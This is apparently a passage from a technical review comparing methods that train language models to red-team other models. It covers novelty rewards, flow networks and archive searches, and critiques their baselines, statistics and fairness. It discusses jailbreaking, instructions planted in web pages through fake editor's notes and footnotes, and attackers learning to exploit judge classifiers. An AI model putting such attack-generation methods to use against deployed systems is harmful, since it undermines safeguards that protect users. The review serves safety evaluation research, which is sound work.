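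The researchers applied success thresholds after training, in a threshold sweep like the one described earlier. The success rate at each threshold is the share of attacks whose replies reached that toxicity score. To measure diversity, the researchers drew 100 random samples of 100 attacks each from the successful attacks at that threshold and averaged the results. This excludes failed attacks and equalises sample sizes, but two attackers can still have very different success rates at the same threshold.

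In the text-continuation task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target continued the text. The curiosity attacker succeeded about as often as plain reinforcement learning at every cutoff, so this is close to a matched-success comparison. Its successful attacks were much more varied by both measures.

The researchers also made some of the adjustments to the baseline that a fair test needs. They trained it on the same task at several KL weights and at sampling temperatures up to 2.0, compared with 0.7 in the main experiment. A heavier KL penalty increased diversity but reduced success, and no weight matched the curiosity attacker on both. Higher temperatures helped, but the baseline remained well behind on diversity. These tests are the strongest part of the study because they make it hard to attribute the whole gap to a poorly chosen KL weight.

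The results on the instruction tasks are harder to interpret. The curiosity attacker succeeded more often than the baseline against both Dolly and a GPT-2 model tuned on instructions. Against GPT-2, the baseline's few high-scoring attacks were quite varied, which suggests that it had barely learned to attack. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time against the same GPT-2 model. They trained it on 512,000 attacks instead of 40,000, started from a model that already followed instructions, and used a different judge. The curiosity attacker may well have learned faster at the smaller budget, but the result doesn't show that it would still succeed more often after longer training.

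The diversity scores favour the curiosity attacker because it was trained with the same measures, Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, as novelty rewards. The classifier that supplied the success reward also judged the final results. Hong and colleagues noticed that their attacker sometimes exploited Dolly's tendency to finish an incomplete sentence instead of treating it as a request. Unfinished sentences on a hundred subjects would score as novel on both measures, although a developer might block them all with one change.

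They then attacked Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies, and report 196 successful attacks. The examples in the paper's main text are everyday questions about topics such as careers and college football. Llama 2 gave confused replies, in one case denying that college football was a real activity. A classifier rated these replies 51% to 94% likely to be toxic, but they look like false positives. If this run also used 40,000 attacks, a classifier with a false positive rate of about 0.5% could produce 196 successes by mistake. Some of the other successes may be real, but the count alone is weak evidence that novelty rewards found toxic behaviour in Llama 2.

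### Success as a constraint

Zhao and colleagues argue that an attack whose reply scores 0.96 for toxicity is hardly more useful than one whose reply scores 0.83. An attacker that maximises the score will still prefer the first, and may give up variety to get it. Their method, DiveR-CT, asks only that the average score reach a threshold, c. The attacker in effect maximises

novelty(y) + λ × (R(y) − c),

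along with the entropy bonus and KL penalty from the curiosity method. Here λ is the weight on success, and it changes during training. While the average score is below c, λ rises and success matters more. Once the average is above c, λ falls and the attacker can concentrate on novelty. The score tends to swing back and forth across the threshold, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these swings help by pushing the attacker out of old habits. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the attacks readable.

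The threshold applies to the average, so individual attacks can still fail. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the attackers succeeded 49%, 69% and 87% of the time. Developers can therefore choose a success rate fairly precisely, which makes it easier to compare methods at the same success rate.

DiveR-CT also changes the novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the record of earlier attacks is long, repeating an attack barely changes its average similarity to the whole record. Suppose the record holds 100,000 attacks, and an unusual new one has an average similarity of 0.2 to them. If the attacker writes it 100 times, the average rises only to about 0.201, so the attacker can keep repeating it with almost no loss of novelty. DiveR-CT compares each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the record. After 16 copies, all the neighbours are identical to the attack, so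 the average similarity is 1 and the attack has no novelty left.

The researchers did compare diversity at matched success levels. They lowered the curiosity method's weight on success until its success rates roughly matched those of DiveR-CT at two of the thresholds. At the third, the default weight already matched. These are the averages over three runs, with diversity measured on successful attacks only:

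| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | 1 − Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
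| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

A higher value means more varied attacks in all three diversity columns. An ordinary Vendi score is at least 1, so the rescaled values don't give an effective number of attacks.

The comparison includes plain reinforcement learning at only one success level, where its successful attacks were about a twelfth as far apart as those of the novelty-seeking attackers. This gap is much larger than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues kept the baseline's KL weight at 0.001, a fifth of Tava's, so the penalty barely restrained it. Testing earlier checkpoints or heavier penalties would have shown whether the baseline's attacks could be more varied at a success rate of 50% or 70%.

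The evidence that DiveR-CT beats the curiosity method is weaker. With three runs of each, a difference must be nearly three times its standard error for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. None of the differences in embedding distance comes close. The Vendi differences are about 2.1, 3.1 and 2.5 standard errors at the high, middle and low success levels, so only the middle one meets that threshold. All of them favour DiveR-CT. However, on two measures of wording in the paper's appendix, the curiosity method was slightly ahead at the middle level. For example, 67% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 65% for DiveR-CT.

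The tuning may have favoured DiveR-CT. DiveR-CT shared the curiosity method's other settings but also needed a learning rate for λ. Zhao and colleagues tried three values and kept the one with the most balanced results on the four main diversity measures, which they also used to compare the methods. They tuned the curiosity method only to match success rates. They report that the three learning rates gave very similar results, so any advantage was probably small.

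Another of their tests shows how a reward can affect the measure used to evaluate it. At the middle threshold, they trained a version of DiveR-CT with the old novelty reward, which is based on the whole record. This version had a higher mean embedding distance than the full method (0.411 against 0.391), so it would have looked better on that measure alone, but it did worse on the other three. Training and evaluation used the same encoder.

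The same version helps to separate the effects of DiveR-CT's two main changes, the constraints and the nearest-neighbour reward. Its Vendi score was 0.117, compared with 0.123 for the full method and 0.084 for the curiosity method, so the constraints seem to account for most of the gain. At the lowest success level, adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised its score from 0.083 to 0.102, while the full DiveR-CT method scored 0.128. Both changes seem to help, but three runs are too few to show how much each contributes.

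Zhao and colleagues also measured success with a second classifier not used in training. Plain reinforcement learning did much worse by this standard, which suggests that it had partly learned to exploit the training classifier. DiveR-CT did better than the other trained attackers at each matched level. The attackers were therefore matched only by the training classifier's standard, though the mismatch makes the baseline look worse. Zhao and colleagues name different second classifiers in the main text and the appendix, so it isn't clear which produced these results.

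The tests on the Llama models provide weaker evidence. The researchers set DiveR-CT's threshold to match the success rate of plain reinforcement learning but left the curiosity method at its default weight. The curiosity method's success rate fell sharply, and DiveR-CT beat it on both success and diversity. A heavier weight on success might have improved the curiosity method's results, just as lighter weights had let it match DiveR-CT on GPT-2.

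The paper also gives six examples of successful attacks by plain reinforcement learning on the two Llama models, but the target refuses in all six. The judge scored these refusals between 64% and 83% toxic, probably because they repeat a rude or suggestive phrase from the request. Replies were limited to 20 tokens, so the judge often received only the first sentence. A method that matches this baseline's success rate is therefore partly matching the judge's mistakes.

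### Generated goals and series of attacks

Beutel and colleagues split the task in two. First, a language model generated the goals. For planted instructions, the researchers gave the model a couple of examples and asked for 200 more that were all quite different. For jailbreaking, the model turned an existing collection of human red-teamers' requests into goals. The attacker received a simple example attack with each goal. These examples rarely worked, but their purpose was to supply variety.

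The second part is training. The attacker writes a series of five attacks on the same goal, and after each one learns whether it succeeded and whether it was too close to its earlier attempts. The reward for an attack is

success × closeness to the example × novelty × brevity.

Closeness counts only for the first attack in a series, and novelty only for the later ones. Multiplying the terms makes it hard for the attacker to neglect any of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets 0.09 before the other terms are applied, whereas averaging the two scores would give 0.5. The brevity term is meant to stop the attacker from making its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

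In the full method, novelty refers to style. The embeddings of the example attacks in a training batch mark out the directions in which goals differ. The researchers subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along those directions:

style(y) = φ(y) − φ(y)P,

where φ(y) is the embedding and P is the projection onto the goal directions. Novelty is then one minus the highest similarity between the new attack's style and that of any earlier attack in the series. Using the highest similarity, instead of the average, means that a single close match is enough to lose the reward.

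Their jailbreaking results appeared earlier without the spread between runs, which matters a great deal here. Each trained attacker had three runs:

| Attacker | Success rate | Mean embedding distance | Mean distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
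| Generated goals, single attacks | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Generated goals, series | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Full method: series, style reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than plain reinforcement learning's, and its embedding distance was seven times as high. The methods weren't compared at equal success rates, and the diversity scores include failed attacks. Even so, the baseline scored only 0.02 across 654 different test goals, because it wrote nearly the same attack whatever the goal.

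The success rate of 0.69 ± 0.42 is too imprecise to show much about how well the curiosity method works. If 0.42 is a standard deviation, three runs with success rates of 93%, 93% and 21% would produce this result, and the usual 95% interval for their mean would cover every possible success rate. Beutel and colleagues used the weights that Hong and colleagues had recommended for a far smaller attacker, which may not suit another model. They also measured novelty against only the last ten batches. A few tuning runs might have made this baseline much stronger.

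### How the test favoured attackers trained on series

Beutel and colleagues tested every attacker on series of ten attacks and averaged the results. Two of their own attackers had trained on series of five, but plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity method had trained only on single attacks. From the second attack onwards, those baselines had to respond to a kind of feedback they had never seen in training. The curiosity attacker's success was high on the first attack and then fell, so its average of 0.69 understates how well it did on single attacks, the task it had learned.

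The handicap didn't affect every attacker equally. The generated-goals attacker that trained on single attacks still succeeded 89% of the time. A fairer test would compare all the attackers on their first attack, then compare series from attackers that had all trained on series. The second comparison needs a baseline that is missing here, an attacker trained on series of five attacks and rewarded only for success.

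Greedy decoding may have added to the problem. The curiosity method trains an attacker to spread its probability over many attacks, and testing at a temperature of 0 removes that variety. An attacker trained on series of attempts loses less variety, because each new attempt changes the text it responds to. Sampling at the training temperature would have better tested how varied the baselines' attacks were.

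Both plain reinforcement learning and the attackers trained on series reached 100% success when only the best attack in each series counted. But the general moderation classifier determined which attacks succeeded, so the result doesn't mean that either kind of attacker achieved every specific goal.

Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks, and remark that the curiosity attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their seemingly high diversity scores. This isn't strong evidence, because they read a rival method's output informally and knew which method had produced it.

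Examples published by Zhao and colleagues give a similar impression, however. Of the ten curiosity attacks on GPT-2 in their appendix, eight are yes-or-no questions that start with "are" or "were", mostly about a social group. The attacks from their own method vary more, but five of the ten ask for humour or satire. The ten from plain reinforcement learning are all variations on one word. Ten chosen examples can't show how many tactics each attacker found. They fit the ranking in the diversity scores, but they make the novelty-seeking attackers look less varied than those scores suggest.

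### Which part of the method produced the variety

Beutel and colleagues also trained attackers without some of the reward terms, using one run for each version. In the jailbreaking task, adding the goal-specific judge to the reward increased diversity only a little, and the resulting attacker behaved much like one trained with plain reinforcement learning. Adding the reward for staying close to the example attack clearly increased diversity. Training on series of attacks increased it further but slightly reduced success.

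This affects what can be concluded about generated goals from the comparison, because most of the variety seems to have come from tying each attack to a different example. Attacks that stay close to different examples will differ from each other, and an embedding-based measure will register the difference. A sensible extra baseline would be a success-maximising attacker with the same closeness reward but no novelty reward.

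The experiment on planted instructions was better suited to generated goals, because the goal-specific judge supplied the whole success reward. The experiment did not include plain reinforcement learning or the curiosity method as a baseline. As Beutel and colleagues explain, no general classifier can recognise every kind of planted instruction, but a success-maximising attacker could have trained on the goal-specific judge alone.

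Of the attackers they did test, the one trained on single attacks had a success rate of 0.32 ± 0.10 and a style distance of 0.56 ± 0.15. The full method had a success rate of 0.35 ± 0.03 and a style distance of 0.62 ± 0.06. These ranges overlap heavily, so three runs don't show that training on series of attacks with a style reward was better on this task. The untrained attacker's success rate was only 0.02, so the benefit of training is much clearer than the benefit of rewarding variety.

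### Fairness conditions in the three novelty-reward studies

| Condition | Hong and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Beutel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting model for all trained attackers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same number of training attacks | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since some attackers trained on series of five and others on single attacks |
| Tuned baselines | Several KL weights and temperatures, on one task | Only the curiosity method's success weight, to match success rates | Published settings for the curiosity method |
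| Diversity measured on successes only | Yes, with equal samples | Yes | No |
| Diversity compared at equal success | Roughly, on text continuation | Yes on GPT-2, but at only one level for plain reinforcement learning | No |
| Main test judge separate from the reward | No | No, but a second classifier checked the results | No, but a goal-specific judge gave a second score |
| Diversity measure of a different type from the reward | No | Partly, since the Vendi score was not itself a reward | No |
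| Runs per trained attacker | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In all three studies, lightly restrained plain reinforcement learning produced repetitive attacks, as measured by embedding distance, in at least one main experiment, and novelty rewards produced more varied ones, in most cases without a large loss of success. This contrast is the best-supported result. The rankings among the diversity-seeking methods are much less certain because they rest on smaller differences and uneven tuning.

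None of the three compared the number of distinct tactics using blind human grouping. The closest evidence is from Zhao and colleagues, who observed from reading examples that, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge, DiveR-CT found attacks about cybersecurity and the other methods didn't. This is a difference in subject rather than tactic.

### Varied goals without a novelty reward

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes a different way to supply variety, through the attacker's prompts. Qwen3-235B expands each goal into specific examples and suggests ways to disguise a request, and each prompt combines some of this material. The attacker is then trained with GRPO on a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no readable attack. In the main experiments, the reward does not favour variety, so the attacker is trained to maximise success,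 but on unusually detailed and varied prompts.

The untrained attacker received the same kind of prompts, which made it a strong baseline. On goals from training, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 85% for the best trained attacker. On six goals that neither had seen, such as getting the target to write code that relies on nonexistent software packages, the untrained attacker succeeded 21% of the time and the best trained attacker 29%, while another trained version reached 38%.

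The untrained attacker's successful attacks were more varied, by average embedding similarity, than those of the best trained attackers. This agrees with the usual finding that rewarding success makes attacks less varied, but the effect was small. The trained attackers tended to use the examples and disguises in their prompts, which probably kept them from settling on one approach. In earlier trials with a single goal and a fixed detector as the reward, the attacks were simpler and more often exploited the detector.

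The trained attacker could easily have found more kinds of attack than the untrained one, even though its successful attacks were slightly more alike on average. Over 1,000 tries on the training goals, it would have about 850 successes, compared with about 340 for the untrained attacker. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied, which is the opposite of the usual trade-off.

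The study meets several of the fairness conditions. The trained and untrained attackers came from the same model, and the study measured diversity only among successful attacks on the same goal. The test judges were separate from the training reward: a much larger language model judged the familiar goals, and rule-based detectors judged the new ones. But the researchers chose checkpoints by success alone, so they may have passed over some that produced more varied attacks. They also gave the untrained attacker no extra tries to match the queries used in training the other.

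On some of the generated goals, both attackers scored zero because the automatic expansion had changed the goal so much that the detector was testing for something else. A person should therefore compare the expanded goals with the success criteria before training begins.

The researchers also tried adding a diversity reward, which sometimes produced an attacker that was both more varied and more successful on the new goals. In other cases, training collapsed and left a very poor attacker. The same instability may explain the large spread in the curiosity method's success rate in the experiment by Beutel and colleagues.

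Developers can easily spot a failed attacker by its low success rate and discard it, but they have still used compute to train it. If one run in three collapses, each usable attacker takes one and a half runs on average. A fair comparison would give the success-maximising baseline the same extra half-run of compute, to use for trying another KL weight or generating more attacks.

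## Published comparisons of flow networks and attack archives

A novelty reward changes what the attacker is trained to maximise. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An archive search gets its variety by storing the best attacks it finds in each category. Papers report large gains in variety from both GFlowNets and archive searches, though some of those gains come from an extra training phase or from the way researchers count the archive's contents.

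### What a flow network aims for

Suppose only three attacks exist, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. An attacker that maximises its average reward writes the first one every time, whereas a flow network should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The name comes from picturing probability as water flowing through branching pipes, with one branch for each possible next word. The amount that reaches each finished attack should be proportional to its reward.

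To turn rewards into probabilities, training needs their total, Z, which is 10 in this example. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the usual method, *trajectory balance*, learns Z as an extra number alongside the attacker. Its loss for attack x is

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and R(x) is the reward. The loss is zero for every attack only if π(x) = R(x) / Z. When the attacker writes an attack too often for its reward, training makes that attack less likely, however well it works.

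A KL penalty has the same effect. Lee and colleagues define their reward as

R(x) = π₀(x)^(1/γ) × exp(average log score / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and the score is a classifier's probability that the target's reply is toxic, averaged in logs over five replies. They set γ to 1. The ideal attacker is then

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(average log score / β) / Z,

which is the formula derived earlier for KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with the average log score as the reward. If a developer gave both methods the same reward and the same β, they would have the same ideal attacker. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for generating text, flow networks are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy.

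Even the updates agree on average when the attacker learns only from attacks it has just written. Let f(x) = log π(x) − log R(x). Trajectory balance changes the attacker in proportion to

−(log Z + f(x)) × ∇ log π(x),

where ∇ log π(x) is the direction that makes x more likely. The log Z part averages to zero, because the attacker's probabilities always add up to 1. What remains points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL-penalised objective.

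A reported advantage for a flow network therefore does not show that sampling in proportion to reward is more varied in principle. The advantage must come from another difference, such as the form of the reward, the value of β, the use of stored attacks, an additional training phase or better tuning. Any of these could be useful to a developer, but most could also be applied to the baseline.

The form of the reward can even reduce the variety of attacks that a perfectly trained flow network would write. For example, the starting model might be equally likely to write two attacks. Replies to the first always score 0.99, while replies to the second score 0.99 half the time and 0.01 the other half. At β = 0.1, with the average score as the reward, a perfectly trained network writes the first attack about 130 times as often as the second. With the average log score, it does so about ten billion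 times as often. A developer would want to know about an attack that works half the time, but the network trained on the log score would almost never write it.

### Two phases of training

Lee and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the attacker and first tuned it on 3,003 harmful requests from public collections. In the *flow-network phase*, they trained it for 5,000 updates on 128 attacks each. Each time, the program chose at random between having the attacker write a new attack and drawing an old one from a *replay buffer*, a store of earlier attacks and their scores. The attacker could therefore keep learning from a rare success long after it had stopped writing similar attacks. It often wrote new attacks at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2.0, which widened the search further.

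In the *retraining phase*, the researchers selected attacks from the first phase that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and read reasonably naturally. They then discarded the trained attacker and trained the initial tuned model to imitate the selected attacks, weighting them all equally regardless of score.

The success-maximising baseline was REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty. The team also tested the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues. The table combines the team's exact figures with descriptions of its plotted results.

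| Target | REINFORCE | Novelty reward | Flow network alone | Flow network with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Dolly 7B | Repeats a single attack | Succeeds, with less variety | High success and variety | High success and variety |
| Gemma 2B | 98.5% success with nearly identical attacks | 0% success | 11.6% success | 85.2% success, varied |
| Llama 2 7B | Repeats a single attack | 0% success, embedding distance 0.85 | Success far lower than on Dolly | 62.7% success, embedding distance 0.68 |
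| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeats a single attack | Moderate success and variety | Success far lower than on Dolly | Best balance of the two |

On the models with safety training, the flow network alone was a weak attacker. Its success rate on Gemma was 11.6%, lower than the 18.3% GPT-2 achieved with five example attacks in its prompt and no training. Retraining then raised the success rate to 85.2%. In the experiments on Llama 2, the flow-network phase took nearly 42 hours and retraining took two.

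The baselines had plenty of computing time, with REINFORCE training for more than five days on Llama 2 and the novelty method for more than four, but their settings may have been poor. An attacker that fully optimises a KL-penalised objective produces a single attack only if the penalty is tiny or one attack is far better than all the others. REINFORCE's collapse therefore suggests that the penalty was light or that training ended far from the optimum. The paper's implementation details give β and γ but no KL weight for REINFORCE.

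Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of β for their own method. Without retraining, the flow network lost either much of its variety or much of its success, depending on the value, a trade-off that a KL weight usually controls. Retraining made the results much less sensitive to β. A similar sweep for REINFORCE would have shown whether the flow network was better at the same success rate or only had a more suitable setting.

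On Llama 2, the novelty method produced highly varied attacks, but none succeeded. This looks like the problem Hong and colleagues warned about, where novelty outweighs success in the reward. Zhao and colleagues had greatly changed the method's success rate by adjusting one weight, so its 0% success rate on Llama 2 is weak evidence against novelty rewards in general.

The same classifier supplied the reward and judged the test. This mattered when the team trained an attacker against Llama 2 with a hate-speech classifier as the judge. In four published examples, Llama 2 refused the request, yet the classifier scored the exchange between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same exchanges at 0.02 or less, and the team then used it for all the safety-trained targets. Sampling in proportion to reward does not protect against such errors, because the attacker also samples wrongly scored prompts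 in proportion to their reward.

### What retraining could do for the baseline

Retraining needs only a collection of successful attacks, so it could follow any method that finds some. Lee and colleagues tried it after the novelty method on Llama 2, but none of the attacks from that method's training qualified, compared with 9,021 from the flow network. They concluded that a diversity-seeking method is crucial for collecting the attacks, but they compared only those two sources. REINFORCE would have been a more informative comparison, because it succeeded almost every time on Gemma.

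An attacker that has collapsed may still have a varied training record. In Tava's first study, the tactics that succeeded early in training were quite different from those that succeeded later. A model retrained on the whole record would learn both the early and the late tactics.

Suppose REINFORCE also generates 128 attacks per update for 5,000 updates, and collapses after 250. If 5% of the 32,000 attacks generated before the collapse worked, the record contains 1,600 successes from that period. The 608,000 later attacks are nearly all copies of one another, so a program would have to remove the duplicates before retraining, or the new model would just learn to repeat them.

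Retraining the baseline might bring it close to the flow network on an easy target. It might fail on Llama 2, where an attacker may find too few early successes to learn from, and the flow network's replay buffer could be an advantage there. The experiment would add about two hours to a five-day run. Without it, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the flow network from that of retraining.

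### Stable-GFlowNet

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the trouble with flow networks to the learned value of Z. If the estimate is too low, every attack in the batch appears too rare for its reward, and training makes all of them more likely. If it is too high, training makes them all less likely. These errors cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise when a batch has only 12 attacks, as in this study. In a separate test that built molecules from fragments, trajectory balance converged when the learned value started at 10 but not when it started at 0.

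Their method, S-GFN, makes three changes:

- *Pairwise comparison* removes Z. If one attack has a reward of 6 and another a reward of 3, the first should be twice as likely, whatever the total. The loss for a pair is (f(x₁) − f(x₂))², with f defined as before. It is zero for all pairs only if f is the same for every attack, which again gives π(x) = R(x) / Z.
- *Pruning* ignores pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.6, because such small differences may be noise from the target or the judge.
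- *A fluency filter* replaces the starting model's probability in the reward. It looks at the seven least likely tokens in an attack and removes the reward if they are too improbable on average. This excludes gibberish, to which classifiers sometimes give moderate toxicity scores.

The ideal attacker under a KL penalty keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for equally successful attacks, so in the earlier example it still writes 99 editor's notes for every fake footnote. With the fluency filter, any two fluent attacks with the same reward should be equally likely, even if the starting model would rarely write one of them.

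Kwon and colleagues tested 1,024 attacks from each method against Qwen2.5 1.5B, in three trials. They clustered the successful attacks by embedding similarity and counted the clusters. The success counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successful attacks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for success and entropy | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| Ordinary flow network | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
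| S-GFN | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5% | 26 | 21 |

The attackers in the top three rows have nearly the same success rate, and the measure counts only successful attacks. The gap between S-GFN and the ordinary flow network is about 14 times its standard error, so three trials are enough to rule out chance. This is stronger evidence of greater variety than the results of Lee and colleagues, who compared attackers with quite different success rates.

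The clusters may not represent different tactics. The attackers chose their own goals, so one trick applied to 134 subjects could fill 134 clusters. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 supplied both the reward and the verdicts in the main test, so if S-GFN found many different ways to fool it, those would also count as successful attacks.

The number of tries may also affect the ranking. Each of Jailbreak-R1's roughly 75 successes fell into its own cluster, so its cluster count hadn't begun to level off. Ten times as many tries might have produced several hundred clusters. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger model than the other attackers, and the team used the released version without training it on the target. A plot of clusters against total target queries would show how many queries S-GFN needs before its training gives it an advantage.

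### Which of the three changes helped

Kwon and colleagues also tested the changes separately:

| Training loss | Limit on unnatural text | Clusters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | None | 0 | Not given |
| Trajectory balance | Starting model's probability | 14 | Not given |
| Trajectory balance | Fluency filter | 67 | 85.8% |
| Distance from the batch average | Fluency filter | 106 | 91.4% |
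| Pairwise comparison | Fluency filter | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise comparison with pruning | Fluency filter | 121 | 92.2% |

Adding the fluency filter alone increased the ordinary flow network's clusters from 14 to 67, the largest gain from any single step. Removing Z added about 40 more, and pruning perhaps another 13. Together, these two later changes accounted for more than half of the total increase from 14 to 121.

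The batch-average and pairwise losses differ only by a constant factor. For any batch, the average of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all pairs is exactly twice the average of (fᵢ − mean f)², which changes only the scale of the updates. The difference of 8.5 percentage points between their success rates is therefore probably due mostly to chance, unless the implementations differed in some other way. Pruning's gain of 13 clusters is also uncertain, because it is about as large as the standard deviation between S-GFN's trials in the main experiment.

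The fluency filter would also work with reinforcement learning. If PPO used the logarithm of the filtered reward and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, its ideal attacker would be the same as S-GFN's. This version of PPO would be the best baseline for this study, because any remaining gap would have to come from how the two methods train. In the published comparison, S-GFN beat one version of PPO by a wide margin, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that margin depends on using a flow network.

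### How an archive search works

An archive search usually leaves the attacker's weights alone. It improves a collection of attacks by rewriting them and keeping the best, much as a breeder selects plants. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, which Rainbow Teaming adapted to language models. For the web-page assistant, it might run like this:

1. *Choose the categories.* The rows of a grid could be tactics, such as editor's notes and fake footnotes. The columns could be kinds of goal, such as giving health advice or changing the tone of the summary.
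2. *Add some starting attacks.* These can come from a public collection or from a language model.
3. *Pick a parent and a destination.* The program might pick an editor's note about exercise and the cell for fake footnotes about tone.
4. *Mutate the parent.* A language model rewrites the note to fit the destination cell. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent.
5. *Test the new attack.* The target responds, and a judge scores the response.
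6. *Replace the old attack.* If the cell is empty or the new attack scores higher than the one in it, the new attack takes the cell.

The program then repeats from the third step, often for thousands of rounds. A strong attack written as an editor's note can't replace a mediocre one written as a footnote, because the two occupy different cells. The footnote attack may later become the parent of a better attack in a third cell.

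This works only if attacks are in the correct cells. The standard algorithm uses a separate function to classify each new attack, but RainbowPlus files an attack in the cell that the mutating model was told to target. If the model was told to write a footnote and wrote another editor's note instead, the note would still count as a footnote.

### Several attackers and one grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine an archive with trained attackers. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. It trains four GPT-2 attackers, each responsible for some of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives a category and a style, and earns a reward of

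probability of the category × probability of the style × toxicity score.

Separate judge models estimate the probabilities. The replay buffer has a section for each cell, so examples of a common style can't displace those of a rare one. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns each style based on which attacker writes it most often. The underlying training method is Lee and colleagues' flow network.

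The single-attacker baselines were REINFORCE with a KL penalty and the ordinary flow network. The researchers ran each method five times and gave all the methods the same number of evaluations and training steps. They put each method's attacks into the grid and measured *coverage*, the share of cells with at least one attack, and the *QD-score*, the sum of each cell's best toxicity score. In the table, the number after each coverage figure is the average best score in a filled cell, calculated from those two measures.

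| Target | REINFORCE | Flow network | Supervised tuning with the grid | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58%, 0.72 | 74%, 0.70 | 75%, 0.55 | 96%, 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58%, 0.72 | 75%, 0.67 | 83%, 0.52 | 98%, 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68%, 0.78 | 80%, 0.82 | 82%, 0.80 | 98%, 0.86 |

QDRT filled many more cells, but the best attacks in them were not consistently stronger. A cell counts as filled even if its best attack has a low score, so high coverage doesn't necessarily mean the attacks succeeded. The researchers also plotted the share of cells above each score threshold. QDRT stayed ahead as the threshold rose, so failed attacks can't account for its whole lead.

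The comparison strongly favours QDRT because the grid used to test the methods also determines QDRT's training prompts, reward, replay buffer and division of labour. REINFORCE and the ordinary flow network were not trained to fill the grid's cells.

The supervised attacker shows how much the list of categories and styles contributes to coverage. The researchers trained it to imitate attacks labelled with their category and style, then prompted it for attacks in each combination. Without reinforcement learning, it covered more combinations than REINFORCE on every target and slightly more than the flow network. A fairer success-maximising baseline would start from this supervised attacker, receive a category and style in each prompt, and be rewarded for toxicity alone.

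Having several attackers may also help by itself. In an earlier experiment on smaller targets, several ordinary flow-network attackers, without the rest of QDRT, beat the single attackers on both measures. Pooling four REINFORCE runs, each with a quarter of the budget, would test whether specialised training adds anything beyond the benefit of having several attackers. On Gemma 2 9B, QDRT covered 96% of cells with two attackers and 98% with four or eight, so it doesn't seem to need many.

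Wang and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the model that labelled the styles by having Qwen3.6, which had played no part in training, relabel every attack. QDRT's lead over the flow network in QD-score grew slightly on two targets and shrank slightly on the third. This is good evidence that QDRT didn't just exploit one model's labelling errors. But Qwen3.6 used the same list of 11 styles, so the check can't show whether the attacks would look more varied under a different list.

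If a developer needs attacks for these 154 combinations, coverage is the right measure and QDRT is a sensible choice. Showing that QDRT finds more kinds of failure in general would require a list of tactics that nobody used in training.

Using a grid doesn't guarantee high coverage, either. Rainbow Teaming, tested on the same grid, filled 40% of cells on Llama 3.1 and 46% on Qwen2.5, well below REINFORCE, and did better than REINFORCE only on Gemma. However, the starting material was unequal, because Rainbow began with the raw public requests, while REINFORCE began with a model tuned on stronger attacks that another program had developed from those requests.

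### Where 10,418 against 100 comes from

RainbowPlus keeps every attack that passes a score threshold, instead of one per archive cell. Dang and colleagues report that it generated 10,418 unique attacks against Ministral 8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

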